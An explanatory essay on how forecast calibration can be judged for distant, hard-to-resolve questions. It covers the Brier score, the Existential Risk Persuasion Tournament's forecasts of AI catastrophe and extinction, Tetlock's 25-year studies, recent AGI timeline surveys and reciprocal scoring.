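# Calibration on questions that cannot be checked: forecasts of AI timelines and human extinction

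## How calibration is measured, and why distant questions resist it

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gave a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days she gave a 20% chance, and so on. The same check works for politics and economics. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a four-year tournament with hundreds of questions on elections, conflicts, epidemics and markets. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators used research of this kind to identify a group of unusually accurate generalists, the "superforecasters", whose track record covers mostly short-range political and economic questions.

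People now want the same sort of number for much larger events, such as human extinction or the arrival of AI that matches human abilities (forecasts of the latter are called AI timelines). In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over roughly the next century at 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helps to run, collected estimates from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Hardly any of these forecasts can be checked against an outcome, and researchers disagree about what to do with them. Some expect skill on short-range questions to carry over to distant ones, others would score forecasters against one another, and still others think such probabilities should not guide policy at all.

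### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Take three forecasters who answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions. Ten of the events happen.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| A | 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| B | 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| C | 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| C | 5% | 10 | 2 | 20% |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B's forecasts are useless for deciding which events to prepare for. B knows that half of these events happen (the base rate) and gives that figure for every question. B lacks discrimination, the skill of giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. C sorts the events exactly as well as A does, but is overconfident.

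The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Over the 20 questions, A averages 0.16, C 0.1825 and B 0.25, so C, though badly calibrated, does better than B, one of the two perfectly calibrated forecasters.

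A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains why. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out its three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration and discrimination are computed from forecasts grouped by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's probability and the share of its events that happened, with groups weighted by size. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall base rate, weighted in the same way. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the questions. It equals the score of somebody who always states the base rate.

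| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

Calibration can only be judged over a fairly large set of forecasts, although a single forecast can be given a Brier score. If a forecaster gives one event an 80% chance, the share of events that happened will be either 0% or 100%, and neither matches 80%. Any forecast between 0% and 100% would fail to match in the same way, so the question of whether one particular 3% forecast was well calibrated has no answer. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% ten times will see exactly eight of the events happen only about 30% of the time.

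Testing calibration on small probabilities takes far more cases still. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gave an extreme example in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). If each event in a batch has a one-in-a-billion chance, almost certainly none of them will happen, and nobody will learn whether a forecast of 1% or one in a million was nearer the truth.

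### Slow questions, vague questions and extinction

The simplest obstacle is delay. The XPT asked when an advanced AI, defined by a long list of capabilities, would exist. The median answer was 2046 among the experts and 2060 among the superforecasters. Someone who gave even odds on 2060 must wait 38 years for a single result. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback is slow and good short-range proxies are hard to find. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the tournament, estimated in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that if somebody rescored it in 2050 and he came in the top tenth, he would be one of perhaps a dozen people in the world with a good record of forecasting 28 years ahead.

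Some forecasts can't be scored even after a long wait, because the terms of the question are unclear. "When will artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrive?" is the standard example, since people mean different things by AGI. The organisers tried several substitutes. Besides the list of capabilities, they asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, with a panel of experts to guess his opinion if he didn't give one. They also asked how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. AI experts gave that a 25% chance, and superforecasters 2% to 3%. The superforecasters expected the listed capabilities by about 2060 but thought such fast growth very unlikely before 2100, so whether they expected AGI this century depends on which definition is used.

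Precise wording helps a question resolve cleanly, but the question can then miss what people wanted to know. Karger said that his team spent about six months on definitions, and the one for an existential catastrophe caused by AI ran to three pages. McCluskey pointed out that the growth question counted only the human part of the economy, so it would resolve as "no" if an economy of digital minds boomed while the human one stagnated. He also wondered what would happen to the Bostrom question if experts decided that AGI was a confused idea and replaced it with several narrower ones.

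Extinction raises a different problem. The tournament defines it clearly, as a world population below 5,000, and sets fixed dates, but if it happened, at most a few thousand people would be left to score the forecasts. Every surviving record of extinction forecasts will therefore show that extinction did not happen. This also weakens the incentive to be honest. Normally a forecaster who believes that an event has probability q gets the best expected Brier score by stating q, because the expected penalty for stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. If scoring takes place only when humanity survives, the first term drops out. The remainder, (1 − q)p², is smallest at p = 0, so even a forecaster who believed the risk was 40% would do best to state zero.

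Questions about catastrophe avoid this last difficulty. The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and an event just over that threshold would leave most people alive to check the forecasts.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though FRI's own pages give conflicting counts. Williams gives these numbers in a companion post to the write-up of the AI results, but Hadshar, who wrote up those results with the institute, reverses them. The tournament's full 2023 report lists 80 experts by field: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risk generally, 12 each in biological and nuclear risk, and 9 in climate. Hadshar's table also records answers from 88 superforecasters on AI risk, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

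The organisers approached research groups and university departments, and also advertised more widely. A notice in *Open Thread 222* on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten offered $2,000 to $10,000 for about three hours a week over a few months. Participants first forecast alone. In the second stage they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. The third stage combined superforecasters and experts in mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read other teams' forecasts and revised once more. Participants explained their reasons in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

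The organisers scored forecasts for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2030. For later dates, they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say (reciprocal scoring). To reward persuasion, they also gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates.

These were the median final forecasts for AI, as Hadshar reports them:

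| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for catastrophe is nearly six times as high. But both groups gave about 0.004% for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, a result that Karger singled out and that counts against the idea that experts exaggerate every danger in their field. Geological and astronomical records supply something like a base rate for those causes. The groups disagreed where no base rate exists, as one would expect if neither had anything to calibrate against.

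Months of argument did little to bring the two groups together. Between the first stage and the end, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. All of the narrowing came from the experts. Karger called persuasion "largely a wash" and cautioned that news during those months, as well as argument, may have lowered the experts' estimates.

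The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), offers an explanation that bears on calibration. Ideal reasoners who exchanged evidence for four months should have changed each other's minds, but people who look for confirmation of what they already think may not, especially when there is less risk that events will prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Participants also suggested more mundane reasons. According to McCluskey, discussion yielded little after the first couple of weeks but continued for nearly three months, spread over 59 questions. Others recalled that by the time superforecasters and experts met, people were tired and were not required to post.

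### Complaints about recruitment and execution

McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met. Another participant, commenting on the results at Astral Codex Ten, complained instead that the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of it. Someone else wrote that the organisers seemed to have wrongly counted him as a superforecaster, and that only about a third of his group joined in the discussion. A biology expert could not make his case for higher biological risk, partly because rules against spreading dangerous information kept him from giving details. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, and each saw only part of the tournament.

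A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts who signed up had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. That would push the expert median up. Karger also saw selection working the other way. The most alarmed experts may have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters told him they were declining because they thought the risks were not real, so the net effect is unclear.

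The Unjournal published two outside reviews in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. According to *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of the reviews with the later journal paper, their main statistical complaints were that the confidence intervals did not capture the real uncertainty and that there was no estimate of how far the forecasts depended on one another. The second complaint matters a good deal here because 88 superforecasters who belong to a small community and spent months reading each other's reasoning do not amount to 88 independent opinions. The reviews also raised the possibility that showing participants earlier published forecasts had anchored their answers.

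Anchoring was strong in a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament. Several hundred people gave a median 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. FRI then showed them the known probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning (about one in 300,000), and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up with a different list, some respondents picked the lowest number on it. When Karger described this in 2024, nobody had tried the same test on superforecasters or experts, who are more used to probabilities and may be less swayed by anchors.

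### What survival to 2100 would reveal

A better tournament could fix much of this and still leave the two groups almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose AI has not caused human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median probability for that outcome was 99.62%, and the AI experts' was 97%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an outcome favours one hypothesis over another, is 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. A reader who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' figure. The Brier scores would be about 0.00001 for the superforecasters' median and 0.0009 for the experts'.

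Rejecting the 3% figure at the conventional 5% level would take at least 99 independent risks of 3% each, with none occurring, because 99 is the smallest n for which 0.97^n is below 0.05, and there is only one world to observe. Splitting the century into decades doesn't produce more cases, since a 3% risk over the whole period is only about 0.4% per decade, and the chance of surviving every decade is still 97%. The tournament's short-range questions haven't filled the gap so far either, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about existential risk.

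Forecasts of catastrophe are somewhat easier to test than forecasts of extinction. If AI causes no catastrophe by 2100, the likelihood ratio is 0.9787/0.88, or about 1.11 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour, and 24 independent cases without a catastrophe would be enough to reject the experts' 12%. If AI does cause one, the ratio is between five and six to one in the experts' favour, and most of humanity would still be alive to compare the forecasts.

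## The case for trusting proven forecasters on distant questions

If outcomes cannot tell the superforecasters' figures from the experts' for decades, readers can still ask who has done better on questions that did resolve. The argument for relying on those people has four steps:

1. Forecasting skill is a stable trait. People who do well on one set of questions tend to do well on the next.
2. It rests on general habits, such as starting from base rates, updating on news and weighing opposing arguments.
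3. Those habits still help when the answer is decades away.
4. A good short-range track record is therefore evidence that a forecaster's distant probabilities are better than other people's.

There is good evidence that short-range forecasting is a stable skill. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, put the gain from selecting superforecasters at 25% to 40% and from training at 8% to 12%. They also cite studies in which better forecasters gave more complex arguments, updated their forecasts more closely in line with probability theory and distinguished finer degrees of uncertainty. But those studies are short-range, and the same habits may help much less with forecasts over decades.

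Even a year is a long horizon in this research. In the IARPA tournament, most forecasts by Tetlock's team looked one to six months ahead. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the subject for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reproduced an unpublished chart showing roughly how often the team's forecasters put more than 50% on the correct answer. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better, and about as well as they did at 125 days. That is encouraging for the argument, but 2100 was 78 years away when the XPT began.

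### The search for older forecasts

Testing new 25-year forecasts takes 25 years, so in 2019 Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts made at least ten years ahead whose dates had passed. He learned little from them. Many were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have passed a million people in 2000, but the available sources had figures only for other years.

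The forecasters also seldom attached probabilities, so their calibration can't be tested. Most exercises had no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, so nobody could tell whether accurate forecasts reflected skill or easy questions. Participants often had little reason to try hard, since nobody had a concrete plan to check their answers. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts but decided it couldn't support any major conclusion either.

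In 2015, Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Muehlhauser noted that accuracy in Tetlock's data had fallen less over five years than remarks like this had led him to expect. He also noted that most of the 25-year forecasts from the same project would resolve by 2022.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

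In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people to estimate the chances that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people and added 40 questions on whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Four people in the first group and 11 in the second specialised in nuclear proliferation, and nine in the second specialised in secession and border disputes. The others were well-educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country.

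Tetlock and colleagues asked about things that change slowly but do change, so that the questions would be neither trivial nor hopeless. Over 25 years, about 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions resolved as "yes". *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On proliferation, the specialists scored 0.98 at 5 years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists had no advantage.

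An AUC of 0.97 at 25 years is impressive, but it measures only discrimination. Someone who divided every probability by ten would keep exactly the same score. Calibration shows up in the parts of the Brier score, here pooled over the three horizons:

| Questions | Group | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | Specialists | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.078 | 0.034 |
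| Proliferation | Generalists | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.076 | 0.057 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.128 | 0.097 |
| Borders | Generalists | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.128 | 0.092 |

Nearly all of the proliferation specialists' advantage came from discrimination, on which they scored twice as high as the generalists. Every group looks well calibrated, but the measure is too coarse for forecasts of extinction. A miscalibration of 0.002 means a typical gap of about 4.5 percentage points (the square root of 0.002) between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. That is larger than the difference between the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI and the AI experts' 3%. The forecasters of 1988 and 1997 also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and round anything below 5% down to zero, so under the same rules both XPT groups would have answered zero.

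The proliferation result also depends on just three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and none of the other candidates did. Because Tetlock asked about several horizons on two occasions, Pakistan's tests account for five of the ten "yes" outcomes. The specialists' average 25-year probabilities for the three countries were between 71% and 75%, and the generalists' were between 51% and 54%. But the specialists also gave Iran 52%. To see how much luck mattered, the team rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power, and the specialists' advantage grew slightly. It shrank slightly when the team counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as nuclear powers in addition to Iran.

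The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose commentary Tetlock and colleagues summarise, attributed specialists' success on proliferation, but not on borders, to causal regularity. Building a bomb takes known steps, so a specialist can ask whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it feels threatened, and whether other states could reassure it or pressure it into stopping. Borders change in too many different ways for a similar list of questions. Treisman added that expertise helps most with moderately regular patterns, because very regular ones are obvious to everyone and irregular events have no pattern to find. His explanation fits the results, but he offered it after they were known, and two subjects are not enough to test it. If he is right, some distant AI questions should be much easier than others. Forecasters can extrapolate computing power or benchmark scores from years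 of data, but they have no earlier case of extinction by AI to show them what steps lead to it.

The study therefore gives the transfer argument mixed support. It shows that some people could discriminate well 25 years ahead, which Tetlock had doubted. But Tetlock did not pick anyone for their track record. Where the groups differed, the one that knew the subject did better, which fits poorly with the view that general habits matter most.

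Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the decline in accuracy and projected them forward. After a century, both groups would still beat someone who always says 50% on proliferation, but on borders they would sink to that level soon after 50 years. However, always saying 50% is easy to beat. It scores 0.25, whereas always saying 12% scores about 0.11 when 12% of the events happen.

### Nuclear war and cumulative risk

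The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which comes closest to the questions in the XPT:

| Group | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Generalists | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No nuclear war had broken out by 2022, so the specialists have the better scores so far. If one had broken out before 2007, their average Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the other group. As with extinction, the lowest probability scores best as long as the event doesn't happen. The track record also doesn't help us choose between the two groups' open forecasts, because they nearly agree about the next 50 and 100 years.

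Researchers can check whether a person's probabilities for different periods fit together without waiting for the outcomes. If the risk in each period is a constant f, the risk over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so an annual risk of 1% becomes 63% over a century. On this assumption, someone who gives a country a 10% chance of going nuclear within five years should give it 19% for ten years and 41% for 25. Tetlock and colleagues compared people's longer-term forecasts with those implied by their 5-year forecasts and found an average difference of 8 percentage points. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their numbers too slowly. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. The team took this as a sign that coherent forecasters are also more accurate, although expertise had no significant effect on coherence in their regression.

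This check does not work well for AI, because the formula assumes a constant risk. The XPT's AI experts gave a median probability of 0.02% for extinction by 2030. A constant rate would imply about 0.2% by 2100, but their median for 2100 was 3%. The superforecasters' figures rise even more steeply, from 0.0001% to 0.38%. These forecasts need not be incoherent, since both groups presumably expected AI to become more dangerous as it improved, but the formula can't be used to work out how quickly the risk would grow.

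### The first XPT questions to resolve

The XPT included superforecasters, who have proven track records. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The superforecasters' earlier success gave them no edge over the experts, but they did about as well without specialist training, as one would expect if general habits matter a lot.

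On AI the superforecasters did worse. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
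| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' forecast by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1, but that would count one surprise four times, namely that language models improved faster than expected. The superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were also further off on the price of green hydrogen. They seem to have expected more change in general, which was right for AI and wrong for climate technology.

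Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend. Averaging also helped in the 25-year study, most of all at 25 years. For distant questions, pooling many forecasters may help more than finding the best ones.

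Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of existential risk. This is evidence against a strong relationship, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected. Even if all 169 participants were included, the margin of error on such a correlation would be about 0.15 either way, and for the 32 AI experts alone it would be about 0.36. Scores on 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, which pulls any correlation towards zero. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.28 would look like 0.15.

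A correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of risk could not show whether skill carries over to distant questions. It would show whether accurate forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates, but not whether those estimates are right. If the true risk lay near the middle of everyone's estimates, the best forecasters could cluster around it and the correlation would still be zero. The null result matters more for a practical reason, which is that someone who decided to trust the most accurate XPT participants would still not know whether to prefer the low figures or the high ones. More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

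### Recent forecasts of AI timelines

Experts and superforecasters now give similar AI timelines, so choosing between them by track record would change the forecast little. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey run in April and May 2026 as part of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. It asked when most panellists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

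Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the dates by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not to have arrived. With an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes this century, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so their overall probability passes 50% in the late 2050s.

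LEAP did not include a question about the date of AGI in 2025, so we can't tell how far these medians have moved. It did repeat a question about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, as we would expect if they had underestimated AI progress and were updating well.

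The panel also made a forecast that resolves within months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 80% time horizon as the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model should complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the LEAP survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

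On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put the 80% time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts'. A month later, METR (2026) tested a newer model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the newer model generally outperformed that early version, so all three medians will almost certainly turn out too low.

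Extrapolating a simple trend would have done better. The record was 25 minutes in August 2025, when tdo (2025) reported METR's result for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. It then rose 3.6-fold in a little over eight months, though METR enlarged its set of tasks in between. The same growth over the rest of 2026 would give 5.4 hours. Cotra (2026), who is closer to the subject, also found that she had been too cautious. She wrote in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that her January forecasts for software engineering, which used METR's 50% measure, already looked much too conservative.

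A panellist who badly underestimated AI's performance on METR's benchmark could still be right about AGI in 2050, because that forecast depends on how well AI does people's actual jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated from other benchmarks to an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks by September, but calculated from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work that the equivalent there was around ten minutes. The gap is so wide partly because benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work.

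## The case for scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasters by how accurately they predict what other forecasters will say, so they can be scored this week on a question about 2100. Supporters hope that careful people who try to predict other careful people will do the same research, and reach the same answers, as people who try to predict the world. The idea goes back at least to 1936, when John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Keynes used the contest to explain how investors can lose sight of what a company is worth, so supporters of reciprocal scoring need some reason to expect forecasters to do better.

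### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set out the procedure:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records and divide them into two groups that have no contact with each other.
2. The members of each group research the question and discuss it among themselves.
3. Each member submits a forecast.
4. The organisers work out each group's median and pay every forecaster for closeness to the other group's median.

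Scoring forecasters against one another rewards agreement, and people can agree on a bad answer. In the team's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three answers match and nothing otherwise. Once all three give the same answer, nobody gains by switching, so 0 and 100 million are equilibria as well as 500 million. The organiser can't reward only the answer of 500 million, because that is the number she is trying to find out.

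Karger and colleagues remove the lazy equilibria by adding assumptions. Anna always does the full work, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the tournament does, even if they don't know who. The prize is large enough to justify the effort. Everyone believes that people who do the full work will arrive at the same answer (a common prior). Under these assumptions, Bob knows that an answer of 0 can't win.

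This guarantee gives Bob no reason to do the work if he expects Charlie to say 0, because then no answer of Bob's can win the prize. Charlie can reason the same way about Bob. The practical version with two groups has a similar problem. In a group of 12, the median is still 0 if one forecaster is careful and the other 11 answer 0. Laziness is unprofitable only if most members of at least one group are careful and the others know it.

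In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that good forecasters who expect bad ones in the pool will copy the bad answers. Scoring forecasters against one another therefore suits people who are good at forecasting, know that the others are good, and know that the others know it too. This is a good reason to recruit superforecasters.

### Caring about the truth and caring about the prize

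Karger and colleagues also give a model of how a forecaster weighs the truth against the views of others. She spends effort e, at a cost C(e), and gets a noisy estimate θᵢ of the true value θ. The variance of the estimate is 1/e, so more effort makes it more precise. She then chooses her forecast f to maximise

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. Her best forecast is a weighted average:

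f = [α × (her estimate of θ) + π × (her estimate of f̄)] / (α + π)

If she thinks the others' information is as unbiased as her own and they will report it honestly, θᵢ is her best guess at both the truth and the average forecast, so she reports θᵢ whatever the weights are. The prize still affects how hard she works. With honest reports, her expected loss from the first two terms is (α + π)/e, so a larger π makes extra effort more worthwhile.

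Caring about the truth, even slightly, also keeps the group from drifting away from honest estimates. Suppose everyone expects everyone else to add 10 to their honest estimates. If α is zero, adding 10 is each person's best reply, so the whole group can keep doing it. If α is positive, each person wants to add a little less than the others do, and the only stable amount to add is zero.

### Errors that everyone shares

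The model assumes that people's estimates centre on the truth, θ. Suppose they centre on θ + b instead, perhaps because everyone has read the same papers. The average forecast is then also θ + b. An honest forecaster's expected squared distance from that average is still 1/e, so she scores as well as she would if b were zero, but her expected squared error against the truth is 1/e + b². Bigger prizes and larger groups can reduce the noise, but they don't change b, and no one can detect b from the scores.

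Anyone who notices the error has little incentive to correct it. Suppose the shared information points to 2060 for some AI milestone, but the right answer is 2040. A forecaster who works this out, and thinks nobody else has, should report 2060 − 20 × α/(α + π), where α is the weight she gives to being right and π is the weight she gives to matching the others. If matching the others matters nine times as much to her as being right, she will say 2058.

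In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues acknowledged that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions" and called measures of this kind "silver-standard". They wanted to pair questions about distant events with questions about other people's forecasts, and to trust the scores only where they reduced noise or bias or helped predict real outcomes. They also hypothesized that under reciprocal scoring, accuracy would fall more slowly as questions looked further ahead, because people who will get a score within days may be more careful than people who must wait 20 years. The curves they drew to illustrate this were guesses.

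The Forecasting Research Institute found shared errors about AI when the first XPT questions resolved. A forecaster who in 2022 gave AI a 60% chance of winning Mathematical Olympiad gold would have been far from both groups' medians, so reciprocal scoring would have penalised her.

Private information causes a related problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language few others know should ignore it if she expects the other group to have missed it. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a team of 12, the chance is 28%. Whoever finds the article must also convince enough teammates to move the median. That may be impossible for some existential risks, as it was for the biology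 expert in the XPT who could not give details of a dangerous technology.

Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. To prevent this, the researchers suggest hiding who is on which team, monitoring how people reach their forecasts, and comparing each forecast with those of several other teams or of randomly chosen members of those teams. They also suggest discouraging laziness by requiring visible contributions to team discussions and giving prizes for well-argued explanations. Alexander wasn't sure these precautions would stop a determined cheater, but thought most tournaments work well enough despite similar weaknesses.

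### Tests on short-range questions and COVID-19 policy

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tried the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, less than four weeks away, including COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. The team randomly assigned participants to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. In one group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. The team called this Brier scoring. In another, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, the team chose the winners at random.

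The main measure was the squared error of each person's median estimate, rescaled so that the control group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The secondary measure used all five points that participants gave on each probability distribution, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Lower numbers are better on both:

| Group | People | Median error, main measure | Median error, secondary measure |
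|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy incentive | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat having no incentive. On the main measure, the group means differed by 0.06 in favour of Brier scoring, with a margin of error of about 0.13 either way, so the experiment found no significant difference between the two methods but couldn't rule out a real one. On the secondary measure, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than Brier scoring.

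The incentive seems to have worked by making people try harder, since they weren't especially good at imitating superforecasters. The reciprocal group spent a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 in the control group. Its median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, while the superforecasters' was about 75,000.

The experiment had two advantages that extinction questions lack. Participants had a link to past data for every question, which gave them a sensible starting point. The superforecasters they were trying to match were also competing under Brier scoring, so the target depended on outcomes that would be known within weeks. The experiment therefore shows that a panel's forecasts can substitute for actual outcomes when its members are known to be good at that kind of question, but it doesn't show what happens when two groups can only try to match each other,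 or when nobody knows whether either group is any good.

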